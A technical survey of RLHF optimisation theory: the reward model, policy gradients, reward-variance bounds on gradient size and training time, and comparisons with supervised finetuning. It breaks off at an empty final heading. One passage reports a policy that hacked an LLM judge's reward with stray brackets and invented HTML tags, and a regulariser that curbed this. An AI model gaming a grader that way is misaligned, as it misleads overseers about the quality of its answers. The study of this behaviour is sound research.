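# Optimisation theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback: flat objectives, reward structure and convergence

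## The RLHF objective and the policy gradient methods that maximise it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns from their comparisons to give any response a numerical score, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarisation. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with the success of ChatGPT's release. It is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text from a large corpus.

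The optimisation theory of RLHF concerns the last stage, in which a way of scoring outputs already exists and an algorithm changes the model's parameters in small steps to raise the score. During training, the score may barely change for a long time while the model is still mediocre, even though much higher-scoring models exist. The theory is an attempt to explain when this happens and how long it lasts.

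### From comparisons to an objective

In this literature the language model is a *policy* π, a probability distribution over responses, where π(y|x) is the probability of the complete response y to the prompt x. Most later work follows the three-step recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper.

The first is supervised finetuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example responses for a dataset of about 13,000 prompts, and training maximised the likelihood of those responses by minimising the average of −log π(y|x).

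In the second step contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. A *reward model* r(x, y) then learned to predict the winner of each pair through the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each response an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the leader a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's value plus random Gumbel noise and picks whichever looks larger. Fitting the model means minimising −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over the pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant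 to every score doesn't change it. This allowed the InstructGPT team to shift the scores so that the contractors' own examples averaged zero.

The reward model stands in for an unobservable score that is assumed to underlie people's preferences. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this score the *ground truth reward*.

The third step needs prompts but no further human labels. The algorithm looks for parameters θ that maximise

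J(θ) = average over prompts x of [ E r(x, y) − λ · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)) ],

where E is the expectation over responses y drawn from the current policy π. The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL penalty, which charges the policy for departing from a *reference policy* π_ref, usually the model that came out of SFT. The KL divergence is the expectation, again under π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it is zero when the two policies agree. A response whose probability training has doubled costs λ · log 2, or about 0.69λ, each time it turns up. The coefficient λ is often small: *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, reports 0.04. The penalty is there to keep the policy from exploiting a faulty reward model, and its effect on the speed of training is a separate question. Some InstructGPT models had a further term in their objective,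 which rewarded them for still predicting ordinary text well. The theory leaves that term out.

### Four kinds of policy, and the landscape

How hard J is to maximise depends on how the policy's parameters determine its probabilities. Nearly every policy considered here is a softmax policy, which means it computes its probabilities with the *softmax*. This function takes a list of real numbers, called logits, exponentiates each one and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials. For example, logits of 0, 0 and log 2 become probabilities of ¼, ¼ and ½.

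A real language model is an *autoregressive policy*, which generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network computes logits from the prompt and the tokens so far, and the softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of ten tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.35.

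That network is too complicated for most proofs of convergence, so theorists often work with a *tabular policy*, which has one free logit for each pair of prompt and response. A tabular policy can't be built at scale, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about 16 billion responses of length two alone. It also can't transfer learning between prompts, because each prompt has its own parameters. The *softmax linear policy* lies between the network and the tabular policy. Its logit for a response is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, so prompts can share parameters and learning can transfer. A tabular policy is the special case with a separate feature for every pair. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the softmax linear policy to model finetuning on top of frozen pretrained features. Their convergence guarantees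 also require the reward to be linear in the same features, which is a strong assumption.

Papers on this subject often describe the objective as a *landscape*. Each point in it is a setting of all the model's parameters, and so a policy, and the height at that point is the value of J. An excellent response, which is not itself a point in the landscape, adds to the height at a point only in proportion to the probability that the policy there gives it. A prompt can therefore have thousands of excellent possible responses while the landscape around the starting model is flat in every direction.

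### The policy gradient

An algorithm that climbs this landscape needs the slope. Take one prompt, set λ to zero, and write V for the expected reward, the sum over all responses of π(y) r(y). Only π depends on the parameters, so the gradient is

∇V = Σ r(y) ∇π(y).

This sum runs over every possible response, far too many to list. But the derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log π(y) = ∇π(y)/π(y), hence ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and substituting this yields

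∇V = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y) ].

This is the log-derivative trick. It turns the sum into an expectation under the policy, which a computer can estimate by sampling responses, scoring them and averaging. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies each term, and the method never differentiates it.

Because probabilities sum to one, the expectation of ∇log π(y) is zero. Subtracting a constant b, called a *baseline*, from every reward therefore leaves the gradient unchanged, though it can make estimates from samples much less noisy. The same formula also handles the KL penalty if r(y) is replaced by r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), because the extra term from differentiating log π(y) in this new reward averages to zero.

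For a tabular policy the formula becomes very simple. Raising the logit of y by a small amount raises log π(y) at the rate 1 − π(y) and lowers the log-probability of every other response at the rate π(y). Putting these rates into the expectation gives the form from which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, start their analysis:

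∂V/∂θ(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − V).

Consider a policy with three responses, A, B and C, whose expected reward is 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.26.

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward minus 0.26 | Derivative | Probability after one step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.156 | 0.535 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.119 | 0.411 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.037 | 0.054 |

The step raises the expected reward from 0.26 to 0.30, and nearly all of the gain comes from B. C is the best response, but the derivative for B's logit is three times as large because B is seven times as common. Each derivative is the response's probability multiplied by its reward minus the expected reward. When the *reward variance* is low, meaning that every response the policy is at all likely to produce earns roughly the same reward, all the derivatives are small.

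### Why expected reward is not concave

A function is *concave* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph. The gap between a concave function's current value and its maximum is at most the size of the gradient times the distance to the best point. If the objective were concave, a gradient close to zero would therefore mean that its value was close to the maximum, unless the best point was very far away.

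Expected reward is not concave in the logits, even with two responses. Suppose the first response has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, and let d be the first logit minus the second. The expected reward is then the probability of the first response, σ(d), which is an S-shaped curve. It is 0.018 at d = −4 and 0.5 at d = 0, so the line between those points has height 0.259 at d = −2. A concave curve would lie on or above that line, but σ(−2) is only 0.119. Mei and colleagues prove the same result with three responses.

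The S-curve still rises everywhere, so it has no local maxima, but it is nearly flat at its lower end. Its slope with respect to the good response's logit is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 at d = 0, about 0.018 at d = −4 and about 0.00005 at d = −10, where the policy is nearly as bad as possible. The curve is equally flat at the top, so the size of the gradient alone cannot distinguish a nearly optimal policy from a very bad one.

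Supervised finetuning on the good response behaves quite differently from the same starting point. It maximises log σ(d), which is concave and has slope 1 − σ(d), or 0.98 at d = −4. Huang and colleagues note the same contrast for softmax linear policies in general. The supervised loss is convex (the equivalent of concave for a quantity being minimised), while the expected reward is not concave. Both objectives use the softmax, so it cannot be the only cause. The difficulty comes from averaging rewards over the probabilities the softmax produces.

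### Gradient flow and the working algorithms

Proofs usually idealise gradient ascent. In *gradient flow*, the parameters start at the reference policy and move continuously, with dθ/dt = ∇J(θ). This is the limit of gradient ascent as the steps shrink, and training time t corresponds roughly to the number of steps multiplied by their size. Razin and colleagues justify the limit by the small learning rates that RLHF uses; *DeepSeekMath*, for example, uses 0.000001. Mei and colleagues keep discrete steps but, like Razin and colleagues, assume the exact gradient, which is not available when training a language model.

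In practice, algorithms estimate the policy gradient from samples. REINFORCE, the oldest, draws responses from the current policy, multiplies each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and updates the policy in the direction of the average. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), takes several steps on each batch of responses. It weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio so that large changes don't improve the objective further. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to supply baselines.

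*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) brought REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) to RLHF. Instead of using a critic, RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the others. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but subtracts the mean reward of the whole group of responses and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, RLOO multiplies the gradient of the rewarded response's log-probability by 1 and those of the others by −0.33, while GRPO multiplies them by 1.73 and −0.58.

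Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a fixed model and returns the one with the highest reward, without any training. If the best response has probability 0.05, sixty draws will include it about 95% of the time. This makes Best-of-N a useful benchmark for what a policy gradient method should achieve from the same starting model.

Theorems about the plain gradient seem to carry over fairly well to PPO and its relatives. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that PPO's gradient equals that of the expected reward at the start of each iteration and stays close to it while the policy has moved little. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping took effect less than 5% of the time in their runs, and that switching it off made no meaningful difference to learning. They also argue that the whole response should count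 as a single action, as it does in most of the theory, because the reward model scores only finished text. The theorems carry over less well to GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

### Learned rewards and checked rewards

Many current training runs replace the model of human preference with a *verifiable reward*, computed by an automatic check. This reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, in which case the expected reward is the probability of a correct answer.

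The derivation of the policy gradient requires only that r assign each pair of prompt and response a number that stays the same when the parameters change. A theorem with only those premises therefore holds whether r is a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a check of a mathematical answer, or any other scoring rule. Razin, Zhou and colleagues set up their 2023 analysis in this generality. The theorems usually also require rewards within a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, but this is a minor restriction because adding a constant to all rewards leaves the gradient of the expected reward unchanged, and multiplying them by a constant multiplies that gradient by the same constant.

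The requirement that r stay fixed is more restrictive. *DeepSeekMath* also describes an iterative version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest responses, and the InstructGPT recipe allows for new rounds of comparisons. A theorem that assumes a fixed reward then applies to each stretch of training between reward updates, but not to the whole sequence. The value of maximising the reward also depends on where the reward comes from. A policy that maximises a learned reward may score poorly on the ground truth reward. A sound check of the final answer leaves less room for this mismatch, at least insofar as the goal is a correct answer.

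## Reward variance and why a small one makes the gradient vanish

In a tabular policy, each logit changes at the rate π(y) · (r(y) − V), so the logits change little when all the likely responses earn about the same reward. The gradient also vanishes in this case for a language model, even though its responses share billions of parameters and a small change to one parameter can alter the probability of every response. The proof uses little more than the softmax.

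### How well a reward separates likely responses

For a prompt x, the reward variance is

Var(x) = E[ (r(x, y) − V(x))² ],

where the expectation runs over responses y from the current policy and V(x) is the expected reward. Its square root, the reward standard deviation, appears below as s.

There is a more intuitive way to write it. Draw two responses y and y′ independently and square the difference between their rewards. On average this gives

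E[ (r(y) − r(y′))² ] = E[r(y)²] − 2V² + E[r(y′)²] = 2(E[r(y)²] − V²),

which is twice the variance. Reward variance is therefore half the mean squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses. In their 2025 paper Razin and colleagues use this identity to explain what the quantity measures, namely how far apart the reward places the responses that the policy is likely to produce.

The earlier policy gave responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. Two draws produce A and B together 42% of the time, A and C 6% of the time, and B and C 3.5% of the time. The squared reward differences, weighted by these frequencies, sum to 0.217. The variance is half that sum, 0.108, so s is 0.33. The pair A and B accounts for 70% of the variance, although C is the best response. With a verifiable reward of 0 or 1 and a success probability of p, the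 variance is p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the policy succeeds half the time.

### The theorem

In 2023 Razin and colleagues proved that for any autoregressive softmax policy, any single prompt and any reward between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · s^(2/3).

The left side is the length of the gradient vector, and L is the number of tokens in a response. The factor γ measures how strongly the network's next-token logits can react to a change in its parameters. It is the largest norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of those logits with respect to all the parameters, at any position in any possible response.

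Neither L nor γ depends on the reward, so for a given model and prompt, the reward affects the upper bound on the gradient only through its standard deviation, s. Making s 1,000 times smaller lowers the bound by a factor of 100. The bound doesn't depend on the expected reward, so for the same s it is just as low for a policy whose likely responses are all terrible as for one whose likely responses are all excellent. Because the theorem gives only an upper bound, it doesn't show whether a high variance guarantees a large gradient.

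### How the proof works

The proof begins with the policy gradient formula, E[r(y) ∇log π(y)], and splits log π(y) into one term per token. The derivatives of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits have the same form as for a tabular policy, and their absolute values sum to at most 2, however unlikely the token is. Multiplying them by the Jacobian gives a vector of norm at most 2γ per token, or 2Lγ for the whole response.

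Next, we pick a threshold c and call a response an outlier if its reward differs from V by more than c. We replace each outlier's reward with V and track the error this introduces.

By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity is far from its mean, the outliers have total probability at most s²/c². Each replacement changes a reward by at most 2, and that change multiplies a vector of length at most 2Lγ, so the error is at most 4Lγs²/c².

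After the replacement, every reward lies within c of V. As in the tabular formula, but applied one token at a time, the derivative for a token's logit at each position is the token's probability times the change in expected reward from choosing that token. This change is at most 2c and the probabilities sum to one, so the L positions together contribute at most 2Lγc.

Adding the two parts gives 4Lγs²/c² + 2Lγc. Lowering the threshold c shrinks the second term but increases the first. Setting c = s^(2/3) makes both terms proportional to s^(2/3), for a total of 6Lγs^(2/3).

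A more direct argument gives a better bound. Subtracting V as a baseline turns the gradient into E[(r(y) − V) ∇log π(y)]. The vector ∇log π(y) is never longer than 2Lγ, and the average of |r(y) − V| is never more than s, so

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 2 · L · γ · s.

Since s cannot exceed 1 for rewards between −1 and 1, this direct bound is always lower than the theorem's. For the policy over A, B and C (a tabular policy, so L and γ are both 1), the gradient has length 0.20, the direct bound is 0.66 and the theorem's is 2.86. The theorem improves on the trivial bound of 2Lγ only when s is below about 0.19. The power of 2/3 therefore comes from the proof technique rather than from a property of language models, but it carries over into the later bounds on training time.

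*AWPO* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools, derives the same link differently, using the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ∇log π(y) multiplied by its transpose. The paper's formula for the squared gradient implies that the gradient's length is at most s times the square root of that matrix's largest eigenvalue. This bound replaces the worst case over all possible responses with an average over the ones the policy produces.

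Both arguments use the softmax to bound ∇log π(y), so a response's contribution to the gradient is at most proportional to its probability. If the parameters were the probabilities themselves, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to π(y) would be r(y), however small π(y) was. A one-in-a-million response with a reward of 1 would then have a derivative of 1, while neighbours with a reward of 0 would have a derivative of 0. Under the softmax, this difference almost disappears from the gradient because the response is so unlikely. *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) describes a related effect, the "softmax gravity well", in which gradient ascent on any expectation under a softmax is sensitive to where the parameters start.

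### One policy under four rewards

The table below applies the definition to a tabular policy that gives three responses probabilities of 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5. The first row is an example from Mei and colleagues, with a constant subtracted from each reward.

| Rewards | Expected reward | Shortfall from the best | Reward variance | Length of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0024 |
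| 0, 1, 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0024 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 9.98 | 0.2 | 0.024 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.498 | 0.502 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

With rewards of 1, 0 and 0, the two likely responses both receive 0, so the policy misses almost all the available reward. Yet its gradient is less than a hundredth as long as with rewards of 0, 1 and 0, which give the two likely responses different rewards.

With rewards of 0, 1 and 1, both likely responses are equally good. The variance and the length of the gradient are the same as when both were bad, but now there is almost nothing left to gain. So a low reward variance signals a problem only when the expected reward is also well below what some other policy could achieve. This is easy to check for a verifiable reward, because the best possible value is 1. With a learned reward, which has no known ceiling, someone who sees a small gradient has to find out whether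 better responses exist in some other way, such as scoring human-written responses or drawing a very large number of samples.

Multiplying the first set of rewards by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 and the gradient by 10, but the reward still fails to separate the two common responses. Without a KL penalty, this has the same effect on plain gradient ascent as raising the learning rate tenfold. The raw variances of two reward models are therefore comparable only if both models score on the same scale, which is why Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards before comparing variances. Their 2025 paper also gives a version of the bound for rewards between −M and M, with an extra factor of M^(1/3). When all rewards grow tenfold, the product of M^(1/3) and s^(2/3) also grows tenfold, as the gradient does.

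### Near-deterministic policies as a special case

Researchers knew before 2023 that the gradient of a softmax policy vanishes when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one response. The theorem covers this case. If one response has probability 1 − ε, the others have total probability ε, and their rewards differ from that response's reward by at most 2. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from that response's reward, so it is at most 4ε. If ε is 0.0001, the standard deviation s is at most 0.02, whatever the rewards are.

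The gradient can also nearly vanish when the policy is far from deterministic. The policy in the table is close to a coin flip between two responses, and its gradient nearly vanishes when both receive the same reward. This case is more relevant for a language model, which might spread its probability over thousands of differently worded refusals that all receive the same low score.

Razin and colleagues argue that near-determinism itself is unlikely to matter much in finetuning, because language models rarely produce such concentrated distributions. This is plausible at the start of RLHF but less clear late in training on verifiable rewards. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) describes policies that become excessively peaked during such training and gradually lose their rarer correct solutions.

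### PPO and Adam

Razin and colleagues also put a number on how far clipping can move PPO's gradient from that of the expected reward. The difference is at most

(12Lγ/δ) · TV(π, π_old),

where δ is the clipping range, π_old is the policy at the start of the iteration, and TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. The reasoning is that clipping removes a response from the gradient only if its probability has changed by a factor outside 1 ± δ, and such responses can't have much total probability if the policy as a whole has barely moved. Adding this difference to the theorem's ceiling gives a ceiling for PPO.

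This guarantee weakens quickly. With δ at 0.2, a total variation distance of just 0.01 adds 0.1 to s^(2/3) in the bound, more than double the 0.046 that a standard deviation of 0.01 contributes. But the direct argument shows that the conclusion can hold even when the bound is weak. Clipping only removes terms from the sum that makes up the gradient, and what remains is at most 2Lγ times the average distance between a response's reward and the expected reward at the start of the iteration. If the likely responses all still earn close to that expected reward, PPO's gradient is small too, regardless of which terms are clipped.

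Two extensions bring the theorem closer to practice. Razin and colleagues prove the same kind of bound for an objective with a KL penalty, using the variance of the penalised reward, r(y) − λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When training starts from the reference policy, the logarithm is initially zero, so this variance equals the reward variance. *DGRO* (2025) adapts the proof to training on responses sampled from a different policy from the one being updated, where the relevant variance is the one under the sampling policy.

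Adam, the standard optimiser, does not correct for low reward variance when only some prompts in a batch have it. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of how large its recent gradients have been, so a uniformly tiny gradient need not produce tiny steps. But it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, while the theorem concerns one prompt. Suppose one prompt in a batch of two pushes a parameter up by 0.1 and the other pushes it down by 0.001. Adam can enlarge or shrink the combined push, but the first prompt still contributes a hundred times as much as the second, so the parameter goes up. In the 2023 experiments, which used Adam, prompts with a low reward variance improved little. Adam would enlarge the gradients of such prompts only if every prompt in the batch had a low variance, and it would then enlarge the sampling noise too.

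GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards separately for each prompt. For a reward of 0 or 1, the plain gradient equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average ∇log π(y) of correct responses and that of incorrect ones, where p is the prompt's success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor p(1 − p) to √(p(1 − p)). *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses this form to derive an upper bound of 2BT√(p(1 − p)) on the gradient's norm, where T is the number of tokens and B caps the norm of each token's contribution to ∇log π(y). At a success rate of 1%, the division raises the factor from about 0.01 to 0.1, but the factor still goes to zero as the success rate does.

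### Noise in the gradient and flat optima

Reward variance is different from what reinforcement learning researchers usually call "variance", which is how much a gradient estimate changes from one batch of samples to the next. More samples or a good baseline will reduce the variance of the estimate, but neither changes the reward variance, which depends only on the policy and the reward. The theorem is about the exact gradient, so the objective would be just as flat for a developer who could sum over every possible response and eliminate estimation noise.

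"Flat" also has a second sense, in which flatness is desirable. Work on supervised learning has long linked flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, to better performance on new data. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, linking the flatness of the reward around a policy's parameters to the policy's robustness.

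Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call a maximum flat if no parameter change up to a given length lowers the expected reward by more than a given amount. They argue that a sharp maximum of a learned reward is suspicious because very similar responses can get very different scores there, and some of those scores must be wrong if the ground truth reward varies smoothly. Their method subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient length from the objective. In one experiment, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, with another language model as the judge. Without regularisation, the policy learned to exploit the judge with stray brackets and invented HTML tags, and got 21% of test answers correct. It got 24% correct with a KL penalty and 41% with the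 gradient penalty instead.

One line of research treats a small gradient as an obstacle while another adds a penalty to obtain one, because they are concerned with different points on the landscape. Low reward variance at the start of training can make the gradient so small that the reward never begins to rise. Ackermann and colleagues want flatness after the reward has risen. In a summarisation run, they saw the gradient spike while the reward was climbing quickly, then shrink after the reward had levelled off.

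Measures of flatness in parameter space do not make this distinction by themselves. Kim and colleagues, who seek flat optima to keep a model's correct solutions diverse, define sharpness as the largest rise in the loss that any parameter change of length up to ρ can cause. If the loss is minus the expected reward and ρ is 0.1, the policy in the table has a sharpness of about 0.0002 whether its likely responses are all bad or all good. Their training objective adds the loss to the sharpness, so it does distinguish the two cases.

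Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that their penalty could steer training towards flat but incorrect maxima, although they did not observe this. Their theory also assumes Gaussian policies over continuous actions, with a meaningful distance between any two actions. A softmax over text has no such built-in distance, so only the experiments support seeking flat maxima in language models.

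## How much longer training takes when reward variance is low

Training that starts with a tiny gradient may still be fast, because the gradient may grow. For example, the objective x²/2 in a single parameter x has gradient x, so under gradient flow from x = 0.000001 the parameter grows as 0.000001 · e^t and reaches 1 after 13.8 units of time. Starting from x = 0.001 makes the initial gradient a thousand times larger but only halves the time, to 6.9 units.

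If the gradient grows in proportion to its own size, training leaves a flat region quickly. A proof that low reward variance slows training therefore has to bound the gradient's growth as well as its initial size.

### A lower bound on training time

In 2025 Razin and colleagues gave such a proof for any autoregressive softmax policy under gradient flow, with or without a KL penalty. Let v be the initial reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Pick a prompt, and let t be the first time at which its expected reward has risen by Δ. For rewards between −1 and 1,

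t ≥ min{1 − e^(−Δ/9), 1 − e^(−7/(3λ))} / (8 · L² · Γ² · v^(1/3)).

L is again the number of tokens in a response. Γ is the largest value of the Jacobian norm γ across all prompts between the start of training and time t. If v is 1,000 times smaller, the bound is ten times larger.

The bound also holds for prompts outside the training set, and the reward that has to rise by Δ can differ from the one that the algorithm maximises. If a reward model has low variance, the bound therefore also limits how soon the ground truth reward can improve.

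The KL coefficient λ hardly matters here. Without a penalty, the second term in the braces equals 1, so the first term is smaller. The second becomes the smaller one only when λ exceeds 21/Δ, which is at least 10.5 because Δ cannot exceed 2. Typical coefficients are hundreds of times smaller than that.

The proof tracks the variance of the penalised reward, which equals v at the start. As long as the penalised rewards stay between −8 and 8, the gradient of the objective is at most 12LΓ times the cube root of this variance. The variance changes for two reasons. Training shifts probability between responses, and it changes the KL term inside each response's reward. The second effect can only lower the variance. As for the first, the log-probability of a response changes no faster than 2LΓ times the length of the gradient. Writing v(t) for the variance at time t, this gives

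dv/dt ≤ 24 · L² · Γ² · v(t)^(4/3).

This case differs from the example of x²/2 because of the power 4/3. If the variance could grow in proportion to itself, low variance would add only a logarithmic delay. Here the growth rate relative to v(t) is at most 24L²Γ² · v(t)^(1/3), which shrinks towards zero with the variance. Razin and colleagues describe this as the higher-order derivatives of the objective vanishing along with the gradient. The objective is almost flat at the starting point and has too little curvature for a slope to develop soon.

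Solving the inequality limits how far the parameters can have moved by time t. The gradient of any expected reward is at most 6LΓ, so a limit on the parameters' movement is also a limit on the rise in reward:

rise ≤ 9 · log(1 / (1 − 8 · L² · Γ² · v^(1/3) · t)).

Setting the rise equal to Δ and solving for t gives the theorem.

### The Jacobian and the average over prompts

Unlike a tabular policy's Jacobian, a neural network's can change during training. If it grew enough, the reward could rise quickly despite a low initial variance. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and respond with experiments in which variance still predicted how fast the reward rose. Because Γ covers the whole period up to t, nobody can calculate the bound before training.

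The constants are also too small to give a useful minimum number of steps. Suppose responses have 100 tokens, Γ is 10, v is one in a million and the target gain is 0.5. The guaranteed minimum time is then about 0.0000007, which is less than one step of plain gradient ascent at a learning rate of 0.000001. For language models, the theorem therefore shows how the bound scales with variance but can't be used to estimate how long a particular run will take.

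The bound depends on the reward variance averaged over training prompts. If one prompt in a hundred has a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, the bound is only 4.6 times higher than if every prompt had a variance of 0.25. This is reasonable for a network with shared parameters, since training on the one informative prompt may improve the responses to the others. But it means the theorem offers little evidence about a few flat prompts in an otherwise varied training set.

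Using the direct gradient bound of 2 · L · γ · s in the same argument replaces the cube root with a square root:

t ≥ (1 − e^(−Δ/2)) / (2 · L² · Γ² · √v).

This bound is always at least four times the theorem's. It also contains no λ, because the direct bound does not require the penalised rewards to stay within a fixed range.

### Two responses, solved exactly

For a tabular policy with one prompt and two responses, it is possible to calculate the training time exactly and compare it with the bounds. The rewards are 1 and 0, as in the earlier S-curve p = σ(d), where p is the good response's probability and d is its logit minus the bad one's. There is no KL penalty. The two logits move in opposite directions at the rate p(1 − p), so

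dd/dt = 2p(1 − p).

Since 1/(p(1 − p)) = 2 + e^d + e^(−d), integrating from d = −m up to d = 0, where the two responses are equally likely, gives

t = m + (e^m − e^(−m))/2, where e^m = (1 − p)/p at the start.

For small p, this time is roughly 1/(2p). If training instead maximises the likelihood of the good response, then dd/dt = 2(1 − p) and the time falls to (1 + m − e^(−m))/2, which grows only as log(1/p).

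| Initial p | Initial variance | Time under policy gradient | Time under maximum likelihood | Theorem's lower bound | Tabular lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 54 | 2.8 | 0.03 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 506 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 14 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 5,009 | 5.1 | 0.15 | 44 |

Under policy gradient, p grows at the rate 2p²(1 − p)². One factor of p comes from the gradient, and the other from the softmax, which turns a change in a logit into a change in probability. Maximum likelihood removes the factor that comes from the gradient, so a small p grows exponentially, doubling about every 0.35 units of time.

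With both factors, the rarer the response, the longer each doubling takes. When p starts at 0.0001, half of the 5,009 time units pass before it reaches 0.0002, and 90% pass before it reaches 0.001. The expected reward therefore barely changes for most of the run, then rises rapidly.

The theorem's lower bound holds but is very loose. The true time is about 1,800 times the bound in the first row and 34,000 times in the last. As the variance falls by a factor of about 100, the true time rises 93-fold while the bound rises less than fivefold.

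The last column shows a sharper bound that Razin and colleagues prove for tabular policies only:

t ≥ 2n · (1 − e^(−Δ/2)) / √Var(x),

where n is the number of training prompts. It uses the variance of the prompt in question rather than an average, because in a tabular policy no other prompt can affect it. The factor n is there because the objective averages over prompts, so each prompt's logits receive only 1/n of their own gradient. In the example, this bound is too low by a factor of between 12 and 113.

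The bound is still too low because its proof allows the gradient to be as long as the reward standard deviation s. In this example, one rare response accounts for nearly all the variance, and the gradient's length is only √2 · s².

For other rewards, training time does scale as the inverse square root of the reward variance. Suppose two responses are equally likely and a reward model scores the better one ε and the other 0, so the reward's initial standard deviation is s = ε/2. Raising the better response's probability from 0.5 to 0.75 takes 2.43/ε units of time, or 1.22/s. The tabular lower bound is 0.235/s, about a fifth of the true time for every ε.

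Two starting points with the same reward variance can need very different amounts of training time. With a variance of 0.0001, raising the better response's probability by 0.25 takes about 122 units of time if the two responses start out equally likely and have similar rewards. It takes about 5,006 units if the better response starts at a probability of 0.0001 and has a reward of 1.

*MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, presents a theorem in the opposite direction. In its "Variance–Progress Theorem", the expected improvement from REINFORCE is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. The constant of proportionality cannot be the same for all policies. In the two-response example, the expected reward rises at the rate 2p²(1 − p)², which is twice the square of the variance. As the variance goes to zero, this rate falls below any fixed positive multiple of the variance.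 High variance favours improvement, but the size of the improvement also depends on the policy.

### Policy gradient against supervised finetuning

The gap between the two time columns is a special case of a theorem that Razin and colleagues proved in 2023. They considered training a linear classifier with gradient flow. The classifier computes its logits by multiplying an input vector by a parameter matrix, and it receives a reward of 1 for the correct label and −1 for any other.

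The theorem rests on some strong assumptions. The training inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the rest. The initial model misclassifies the input in question and gives all the wrong labels equal probability. The time to measure is how long the correct label takes to become the most likely one. Up to constants that do not depend on the initial parameters,

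- policy gradient needs at least on the order of 1/s², where s is the input's initial reward standard deviation;
- supervised finetuning needs at most on the order of log(1/s).

With two labels and a single training input, the formulas reduce to those of the two-response example, except that rewards of 1 and −1 double the gradient and so halve the time policy gradient takes. The gap between policy gradient and supervised finetuning is similar with more labels. If there are ten labels and the correct one starts at a probability of 0.001, policy gradient takes about 450 units of time and supervised finetuning takes about 4.3.

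This result depends much more strongly on s than the 2025 theorem, whose bound grows only as s^(−2/3), but it covers far fewer cases. Because the inputs are orthonormal, training on one leaves the logits for all the others unchanged, so the classifier behaves like a tabular policy. The assumption about wrong labels then reduces the problem to one number, the gap between the correct logit and the others. Real prompts share parameters, and their bad responses are not equally likely. Razin and colleagues describe the setting as simplistic.

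Supervised finetuning has the advantage because it gives the right answer more weight when the model considers it unlikely. Both methods have access to that answer, since the exact policy gradient takes the reward of every label into account. This difference in weighting is one reason a supervised phase before RLHF can help. In practice, though, supervised finetuning needs someone to supply a good response, whereas RLHF needs only a way to score the model's own responses.

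### Flat prompts in the GRUE benchmark

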